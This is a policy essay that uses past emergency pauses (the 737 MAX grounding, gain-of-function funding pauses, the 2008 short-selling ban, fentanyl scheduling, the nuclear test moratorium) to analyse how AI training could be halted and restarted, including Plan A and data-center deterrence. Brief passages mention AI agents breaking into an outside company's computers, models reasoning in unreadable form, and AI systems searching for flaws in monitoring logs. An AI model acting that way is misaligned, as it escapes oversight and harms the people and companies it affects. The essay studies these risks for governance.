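On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down, and Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American aircraft, responded on November 7 with a directive on how pilots should react.

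On December 3, FAA staff predicted that leaving the software as it was would lead to more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years in an eventual fleet of 4,800 planes, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The FAA let the planes keep flying because it expected Boeing to fix MCAS by July 2019. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) reports that the agency later said it had used the estimate to confirm its decision to warn pilots.

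A rough calculation helps explain the decision. If the predicted crashes were spread evenly over the fleet's years of service, the chance of another crash before July among the few hundred planes then flying was about 2%. But the prediction assumed that 99 of every 100 pilots would react correctly. If only 90 did, the chance would have been about 20%. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react and called the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

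The second crash, on March 10, 2019, killed 157 people in Ethiopia. China, Britain and several other countries grounded the plane within two days, but the FAA wanted better data first. Some of its engineers in Seattle disagreed. According to MarketBeat's *Report FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023), one made a preliminary estimate that implied a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, but managers never reviewed it. On the morning of March 13, Boeing showed officials that the two flights had followed similar paths and that a part from the wreckage was in a position in which MCAS could activate. The FAA grounded the plane that afternoon.

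Federal law lets the head of the FAA issue orders that take effect immediately in a safety emergency. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) grounded these planes, but let those already in the air land and allowed test flights and empty flights to storage. An airline that disobeyed could lose its license. The FAA knew which airlines had the 74 planes in US fleets, and air traffic controllers would have noticed any that took off.

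The order had no expiry date. A Boeing official had told pilots in November 2018 that the software fix might take about six weeks, but the FAA did not clear the plane until November 18, 2020. Engineers had meanwhile found other problems, including wires too close together and faults in the flight computers. Before flying the plane again, airlines had to install new software, do maintenance and retrain their pilots. The grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*. If the Seattle engineer's estimate was right and nothing had changed, another crash during the 20 months of the grounding would have been about 95% likely.

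A later grounding was much shorter. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737-9 over Portland, Oregon, and the FAA grounded 171 planes within hours. Less than three weeks later, it approved an inspection that would let each plane return to service, but refused to let Boeing expand MAX production. Mechanics could see whether a panel was properly attached, whereas in 2019 engineers first had to work out what would make the plane safe. OpenAI's September pause was closer to the 2024 grounding, while a stop over misaligned goals would be closer to the 2019 one.

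### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities. Some of it makes viruses deadlier or more contagious to learn how a pandemic might start. On October 17, 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, put this into effect with its notice *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). The government didn't need a new law, because an agency that awards grants can stop awarding them.

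The pause covered experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make one of these viruses more harmful, or more contagious through the air, in mammals. It did not cover studies of naturally occurring viruses. The pause was voluntary for scientists who already had federal grants or used other money, Instrument Business Outlook reported. Agencies could also exempt urgent work. Francis Collins, NIH's director at the time, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had let ten of them resume.

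Such a definition is hard to apply because it requires predicting an experiment's result. During the pause, NIH let the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance continue work with a laboratory in Wuhan, China, that combined parts of bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth had to stop and report if a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH told Congress that one combined virus had made mice sicker and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH said these viruses were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have become it.

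Officials hoped to spend less than a year writing a policy to replace the pause, according to the Congressional Research Service, but they took more than three. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reports that NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added an extra review for the riskiest proposals. The pause affected only 21 projects, so there is no good way to tell whether it prevented an accident.

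The same delay happened again after President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, a day before a broader policy was due to take effect. He gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed by September without one. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on July 20, 2026, 441 days after the suspension.

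The new policy bans federal funding for experiments that are likely to make any biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as making it resistant to a drug, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent body reviews borderline proposals and may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work is not covered. The suspension ends only when this body exists and agencies have published guidance, which the policy gives them 120 days to do in one passage and 180 in another. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the work as paused. Some infectious disease experts fear the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

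Nearly 12 years after the first pause, federal policy still does not fully cover privately funded research. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all such work in the United States would take a new law. The policy reaches some private work indirectly, because a university or company that takes federal money for life sciences must check all its research in the field, including privately funded projects, and report dangerous ones. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, and the policy does not cover foreign laboratories working with their own governments' money.

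AI companies pay for most frontier research themselves, so a funding pause would hardly slow them. The government could still adapt the reporting rule to require any company that sells AI services to federal agencies to disclose all its capabilities research. That would be much weaker than a licensing law, because a company could avoid the requirement by giving up the contracts.

### Short selling in the 2008 financial crisis

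Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, failed on September 15, 2008. Officials feared that short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, would drive down other financial stocks. On September 18 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, banned short sales of 799 financial companies' shares, starting just after midnight. The SEC (2008) noted that Britain's regulator had taken similar action the same day. Allied agencies with similar powers can therefore act together almost at once.

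The SEC wrote the order in a hurry. The text banned short sales of "securities", but SEC staff told lawyers who telephoned that it covered only common stock, according to Baker Donelson's *SEC Issues Short Selling Emergency Order* (2008). WilmerHale's *SEC Imposes Additional Limits on Short Selling* (2008) warned clients that the SEC had also left some financial firms off the list by accident, and that the ban wouldn't apply to them until the SEC added them. The SEC amended the order within three days. The list eventually grew to nearly 1,000 companies, including General Motors.

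Goodwin Procter (2008) explained that such an order could by law last no more than 30 days in total. The SEC extended the ban once, until the third business day after Congress passed a bank rescue. Congress did so on October 3, and the ban ended on October 8 after 14 trading days.

Economists could measure the effects unusually well because the ban covered some stocks and not others. In *Shackling Short Sellers* (2013), Ekkehart Boehmer, Charles Jones and Xiaoyan Zhang compared stocks under the ban with similar stocks that traders could still short. Short selling of the large companies' stocks under the ban fell by about 77%, so traders largely obeyed. But these stocks became much more expensive to trade. The gap between buying and selling prices widened, trades moved prices more, and prices swung more during the day. Little changed for smaller companies' stocks.

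The effect on share prices is harder to isolate, because news of the bank rescue came out at the same time. Boehmer and colleagues therefore looked at companies that joined the list later and found that joining did not raise their share prices.

*Short-Selling Bans Around the World* (2013), by Alessandro Beber and Marco Pagano, covered about 16,500 stocks in 30 countries that had started and ended their bans on different dates. The bans made trading more expensive, especially in small companies, and made prices slower to reflect bad news. They did not hold prices up, except possibly for American financial stocks. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said at the end of 2008 that the costs of the commission's ban seemed to outweigh the benefits and that it would not impose one again.

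The ban was quick and widely obeyed, but it made the market worse. The damage lasted only a few weeks because the law limited how long the ban could run. Researchers would find it harder to detect a similar mistake in AI regulation, because there are only a handful of frontier companies and a general slowdown would leave no unaffected ones for comparison.

### Fentanyl and its variants

Fentanyl is a powerful synthetic opioid. Chemists can change its molecule in many ways and still have a drug that acts like it. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) used to ban new variants by name, but sellers could have moved on to another by the time a ban took effect. The Federal Register's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2018) shows that the DEA was still listing seven variants this way on February 1, 2018. The DEA banned the whole class of fentanyl variants five days later.

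The DEA used a law that allows temporary bans to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". It gave the required 30 days' notice on December 29, 2017. The new definition covered any substance that differed from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of chemical change, unless another rule already covered it. New variants that fit this definition were already illegal when the DEA identified them. DEA's *Chemical Names of Previously Controlled Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2019) names five such variants.

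The rule seems to have discouraged new variants. In *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that police encounters with these substances fell by nearly 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. China, a major source, adopted a similar ban in May 2019, which may explain part of the drop. The US rule did not reduce deaths. Fatal overdoses involving synthetic opioids rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to more than 70,000 in 2021, mostly because of ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal to sell. Some sellers also switched to nitazenes, opioids whose different structure put them outside the class definition.

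A class-wide rule for AI would probably have the same strengths and weaknesses. A company could get around a law that named particular models or training methods by making a small change, much as Nvidia redesigned its chips after each export rule. A law covering all training would prevent that, but companies could turn to longer inference, as some drug sellers turned to nitazenes. Regulators would have to watch where companies moved their chips and staff after the rule took effect.

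The main objection to the fentanyl rule is that it defines the class by chemical structure rather than by effects on the body. Some of these substances may have little effect, and others might treat overdoses. Scientists warned that the strictest category of drug control would slow the research needed to find out. Civil rights groups objected to long mandatory sentences for substances that nobody had shown to be harmful. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed a permanent ban that would remove most of these mandatory sentences and make it easier to take harmless substances off the list.

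Congress instead extended the temporary order repeatedly, then made the class-wide ban permanent in July 2025. It kept the mandatory sentences but eased some rules for researchers. The broad definition from 2018 survived, although Congress had seven years to narrow it. An AI rule that covered all capabilities research would likewise catch harmless projects, so from the start it would need a quick way to exempt them.

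### Writing an emergency order for AI

The FAA could ground a plane in an afternoon because Congress had given it licensing and emergency powers long before. Existing US powers over AI training are untested. A comparable AI law would license large data centers or training runs in advance, so that an official could stop a run by suspending its license and inspectors would already know where it was. The inspectors would also need enough expertise to judge the risk. A National Academies review found that the FAA had only one recognized expert in the method behind its December 2018 estimate of the 737 Max's risk, according to FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*.

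Licensing alone did not make the FAA act after the first crash. The agency waited for proof that the plane was unsafe, and Boeing held some of the most important evidence. AI companies likewise hold nearly all the evidence about accidents in their own systems. A law could therefore suspend training automatically after certain events, such as agents breaking into an outside company's computers, until the developer hands over its logs and a regulator has reviewed them. Such a law would have required OpenAI's July pause. Some suspensions would prove unnecessary, and a company might be tempted to hide an accident to avoid one, so the penalty for hiding an accident would have to be much worse than losing a few weeks of training.

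An emergency order also needs a way to end. An expiry date limits the harm from a bad rule, while a restart test prevents a company from resuming before it has fixed the problem. The short-selling ban had only an expiry date, and the MAX order had only a restart test. An AI order could combine them by expiring after 60 days and allowing renewal only if the regulator published which conditions the company had not met. The fentanyl ban shows how easily renewals become routine, so longer extensions could require a vote in Congress and a report on what the order had achieved.

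The company should be able to meet the conditions itself. The virus pauses instead depended on officials finishing a new policy, so every missed deadline prolonged them, even for a laboratory that had met every requirement. If the government is late, a milder rule already in law, such as a limit on research compute, could replace an AI order. That would avoid both an indefinite stop and a sudden return to full speed.

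These arrangements would be harder to apply to AI than to aviation. A grounded plane stays where it is, but researchers can copy a suspended model or keep working on its successor. Grounding the MAX also left airlines with other planes to fly and gave no rival country a strategic advantage. Definitions go out of date faster in AI, too. The chemistry of fentanyl hasn't changed since 2018, but at the current doubling time, AI time horizons would grow about 50-fold in the 20 months that the MAX was grounded.

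Aviation regulators also learned from two crashes that killed 346 people but left the institutions that had to respond unharmed. A regulator can learn in the same way from a contained AI accident like the one in July, but it may not get a second chance after an accident on the scale that Amodei fears. An AI order would therefore have to take effect after the equivalent of the first crash, Lion Air's, when the evidence was still incomplete and the official estimate made waiting look reasonable.

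## What happens when a slowdown ends

When an order to stop training expires, companies may have more chips than before, new data their models have generated in the meantime, and research ideas that nobody has been able to test at full size. Progress is then faster than before the stop, and this rebound cancels part of the delay.

A rough calculation shows how much of a delay new chips alone can cancel. Suppose the threshold is 12 months of work away at today's pace and all capabilities research stops, but total chip capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reported. Suppose also that ten times as much compute makes research five times faster, as the AI Futures Project estimates.

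| Length of the stop | Time from the restart to the threshold | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | 9.2 months | None |
| 6 months | 7.0 months | 3.8 months |
| 12 months | 5.3 months | 8.1 months |
| 36 months | 1.5 months | 28.4 months |

*Illustration: data and methods don't improve during the stop.*

The rebound cancels about four months of the delay from a one-year stop. It can never cancel more than the 9.2 months that remained before the threshold when the stop began, so a long stop still postpones the threshold by a lot. But the rebound also shortens the time between the restart and the threshold. After a three-year stop, researchers and regulators would have about seven weeks, instead of nine months, to study the models that come just before the threshold, which are the ones they most need to study. Stored data and untested methods would shorten that period further.

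### How Plan A could make the rebound larger

The best-known plan for a long slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would locate an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centers that both can audit. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would pause at roughly the level of the best human experts, and use AI systems at that level to work on alignment before anyone builds superintelligence in about 2040.

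Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the plan restrains software from about 2030 but lets the number of chips keep growing. In the scenario, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, companies could use all of it for an intelligence explosion. With compute C times as large as at the start, and each tenfold increase making research five times faster,

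speedup = 5^(log₁₀ C)

A hundredfold increase would give a speedup of 5², or 25, so an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033. By 2040 the speedup would be 5⁴, or 625, and the same explosion would take 14 hours.

All of these inputs are estimates. The scenario assumes the growth in compute, and the fivefold effect comes from a model of AI research that nobody has tested under such conditions. The next table varies that effect. The first row uses Gan's square-root formula, and the second and last rows use the range that the AI Futures Project gave for a tenfold cut in research compute.

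| Effect of ten times the compute | A year's progress after a 100-fold increase | After a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times faster | 37 days | 4 days |
| 3.5 times faster | 30 days | 2 days |
| 5 times faster | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 8 times faster | 6 days | 2 hours |

The shortest times are hard to believe. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result, take the same time however many chips a company has. Suppose such steps make up a tenth of the year. The year's progress would then take about 50 days after the hundredfold increase, and at least 37 days however large the increase. It would not happen in a single day, but a government would still have only weeks to respond.

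How much the extra speed matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. Forethought accepts that if an intelligence explosion in 2030 would almost certainly have been fatal, a faster one in 2033 is not much worse. But a shortage of compute might have prevented an explosion altogether. In that case, the chips built during the slowdown would create a danger that wouldn't otherwise have existed.

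Unused methods would add to the problem. Under Plan A, companies publish their research and an international consortium decides which methods are too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could adopt all the banned methods at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try this.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the plan's own analysis, which gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, or 18% over the first three years.

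### Destroying each other's data centers

The AI Futures Project recognizes this problem and proposes letting each country destroy the other's new data centers, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country's new chips would stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the other country. In case someone found a way around the codes, each country would also build its new data centers within the other's reach, with American ones somewhere like Mongolia and Chinese ones somewhere like Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country would be left with about as much compute as it had before the deal.

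Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, defends the arrangement in a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He argues that seizing a data center in Mongolia is less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at one in Virginia. He expects that a year of remaining work might otherwise shrink to about a month.

The threat works only if the other country notices a violation in time. At 25 times the normal speed, three unnoticed days yield 75 days of normal progress. Plan A would therefore publish live logs of what research data centers are doing, so that foreign governments and rival companies could spot a dangerous project almost immediately. Live logs are much better than a monthly audit, but a government that planned to cheat would try to falsify them. Forethought worries that such a government could have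 millions of AI systems searching for flaws in the monitoring. Even honest logs may be ambiguous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, contrasts them with the radar stations that detect nuclear missiles, which give a clear signal of a launch. Governments reading the logs would have to rely on experts who disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

The destruction also has to be fast, because the violator might otherwise disable the codes, send troops to defend the site, or copy its new model's weights elsewhere. A third AI power would complicate the placement of data centers. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers would have to be within China's reach, and the United States would depend on China to destroy them.

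The deal's weakest point is each side's willingness to act against a violation. Fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear first strike, but here it would protect the violator. If the United States broke the deal, China would know that destroying American data centers meant losing its own. By the late 2030s, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which might make up most of the physical economy, to prevent the United States from rebuilding quickly.

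Carrying out the threat would even put China further behind the United States. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. Of the older compute that neither country can destroy, the United States has 80% and China has 8%. If China retaliated, its compute would therefore fall from more than half of America's to a tenth.

Kokotajlo replies that the cost should be high, because otherwise governments might destroy data centers over a trade dispute. He concedes that they might also fail to act when they should. For example, a new American president might announce that superintelligence was now safe to build, and other governments might doubt it but not enough to wreck their own economies. He still prefers that outcome to the present race, because the world would have had several years of slower development in which to prepare. That is a good argument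 for slowing down but a poor one for the deterrent, because a disputed claim of safety is one of the most likely ways for a deal to break down, and the threat is least believable in that case.

Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb data centers without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of two economies. It would also contradict the agreement US officials say Trump and Xi reached in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

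Governments might also use the threat for other purposes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* imagines China destroying everyone's compute because its own economy depends on it less. The essay also criticizes Plan A for having no procedure to settle disputes before they reach that point. Kokotajlo answered that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. Friedman adds that exposed data centers could encourage a government to strike first if it expected to lose its own. Officials would raise all these objections before signing, so the objections could prevent the deal as well as break it.

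### Deterrence by sabotage

An older proposal, mutually assured AI malfunction, needs no treaty. A country that saw a rival getting close to superintelligence would sabotage the project, starting with covert action and cyberattacks and using missiles only as a last resort. If every government expected this, none would try to build superintelligence first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) acknowledges that such deterrence would slow both sides, but warns that it could escalate to nuclear war. It also predicts that the threat of sabotage will weaken as better methods, faster chips and training spread over many sites eventually make large data centers unnecessary.

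Sabotage has the advantage that a government could start today. But it would have to rely on intelligence about secret projects, without the declared sites and live logs of Plan A, and most of the targets would be in the rival's territory. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that this is harder than supporters of sabotage acknowledge.

AI development can also rebound after sabotage. If a country's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, destroying 90% of it sets the country back about 2.4 years. The leading project might lose much less, because the government could give it all the remaining chips. A tenth of the AI compute in the United States at the end of 2025 was about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, not far below the 1.7 million that OpenAI was using. An attack might therefore delay the rival by only a year or two, after which the rival would be angry,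 have a single national project, and have no reason to slow down again.

### Holding chips still instead of software

Forethought proposes reversing Plan A by banning new data centers and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. If the deal collapsed, nobody would have a stockpile of new chips to switch on, and building more would take time. Governments could also choose to allow more chips later, whereas if they had already allowed a hundredfold increase, they would struggle to persuade anyone to destroy data centers worth trillions of dollars.

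The AI Futures Project chose the opposite for three reasons. Nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Kokotajlo suspects that new methods are more likely than larger models to make existing safety techniques fail. And plentiful compute would let companies choose designs that are safe but inefficient. For example, today's models do much of their reasoning in words that people can read, while future ones might reason in long strings of numbers because that takes less compute. If readable reasoning took ten times as much compute, it would slow companies with a fixed supply of chips tenfold, but a growing supply could soon make up the difference.

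Software also leaks more easily than hardware. A hidden project could use any new method it learned about, and after a late start there may be hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips to run it on. Forethought would reduce this risk by improving security and favoring methods that work only at large scale. It isn't sure which approach is safer but leans toward freezing chips first. Kokotajlo calls that a reasonable alternative.

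For a government starting late, the two approaches work better together. Halting chip production gains little time by itself, but it would prevent most of the rebound after a research stop. In the one-year example, freezing the supply of chips during the stop would raise the net delay from about 8 months to the full 12.

In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one commenter proposed destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them, because rebuilding the industry might take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive a broken agreement. Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would be more powerful if nobody else had many.

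Plan A would also strengthen China relative to the United States, because China would gain a larger share of the world's compute and could read American companies' published algorithms. If the deal failed and nobody destroyed any data centers, China would be much better placed to win the race that followed. Even if both sides destroyed them, China would keep what it had learned. Forethought thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a global dictatorship, but it still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

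Freezing chips would preserve most of the American lead, which would make a deal easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing. Friedman sees this as the central difficulty, since terms that attract one government tend to be unacceptable to the other. Still, unequal limits are possible. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, and it kept to that arrangement for more than a decade before giving notice that it would withdraw.

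### The nuclear test moratorium

The moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961 is an example of a pause that ended in a rebound. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the fall of 1958, as talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. Both superpowers hurried to finish their planned tests before stopping. The United States held its last test on October 30, a day before its deadline, and the Soviet Union continued until November 3. The moratorium had no treaty and no inspectors. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce it before doing so.

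At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It began on September 1 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever, at roughly 50 megatons. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been getting ready while the diplomats were still talking. The United States managed an underground test within two weeks but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. In March 1962, President Kennedy said the country had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

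The nuclear test moratorium prevented almost three years of tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and the three countries signed a partial ban in 1963. But the moratorium restricted only explosions, so designers could keep working on new bombs, and the country that chose when to resume testing had its tests ready. A ban on AI training would have the same weakness if companies could still write training code, collect data and plan experiments.

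Countries can guard against a rival's surprise restart by staying ready to restart themselves. When the Senate considered the 1963 test ban treaty, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the United States to remain able to resume atmospheric nuclear tests promptly. This readiness reduces what a rival can gain by surprise, but it also means that everyone restarts quickly once one country does. AI companies whose chips keep serving customers would be ready without extra effort, so an AI agreement would do better to make restarting slow for everyone.

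### Rules for ending a slowdown

The simplest way to end a slowdown is to set a date in advance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a fixed time limit is very easy to verify and could serve while governments work out better conditions. However, companies that don't expect a renewal can spend the last months preparing to restart.

A treaty would probably also let countries withdraw after giving notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* compares the notice period with the time it takes to build a frontier data center, which has been as short as four months. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months. A four-month notice period would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that an earlier study examined. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues proposes 12 months' notice.

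If a slowdown starts late, a country that already has the chips can restart without building anything, so construction time is the wrong measure of how quickly it could restart. A notice period for withdrawal helps only if inspectors stay and the limits remain in force until it ends. Even then, a determined government may ignore it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, but in January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the next day. The United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

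A staged restart deals with the rebound more directly. Regulators could at first limit companies to the amount of compute they used for capabilities research before the stop, with the rest going to customers, and then raise the limit in steps. In the one-year example, the remaining work would take up to 12 months after the restart instead of 5.3. Regulators could also require companies to try out their stored methods one at a time. But inspectors would have to prepare during the stop to check how companies divide their compute.

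Someone also has to decide when each step is safe. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, along with strong public support. Scher and colleagues would likewise continue their proposed halt until the risks were under control, possibly for decades. Neither standard includes a test that a company could pass, so a government could decide whether the consensus was broad enough based on how cautious or impatient it was.

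That leads to the opposite worry, that a slowdown never ends. Kokotajlo imagines talks about a restart dragging on into the 2040s while a hidden project slowly catches up. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that building a dangerous system with the 1.5% of chips missing from the register would take more than a decade. It adds that training may eventually require so little computing power that university hardware is enough, and inspectors could then no longer find every project. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics also remain possible while the world waits for AI that might help prevent them. The commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip factories was happy to wait, and thought that a century of peaceful progress like Europe's since 1926 would make a later restart much safer.

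Past rules suggest that national limits tend to outlast their deadlines, while agreements between rivals more often break down early. The virus research pause outlasted its deadline because officials were late with a new policy, and the fentanyl ban did because Congress kept extending it. The naval treaties, the missile treaty and the Iran deal broke down early because any one government could walk away. A domestic limit on AI therefore needs an expiry date that is hard to extend, while an agreement with China needs a restart slow enough that neither country gains much by leaving first.
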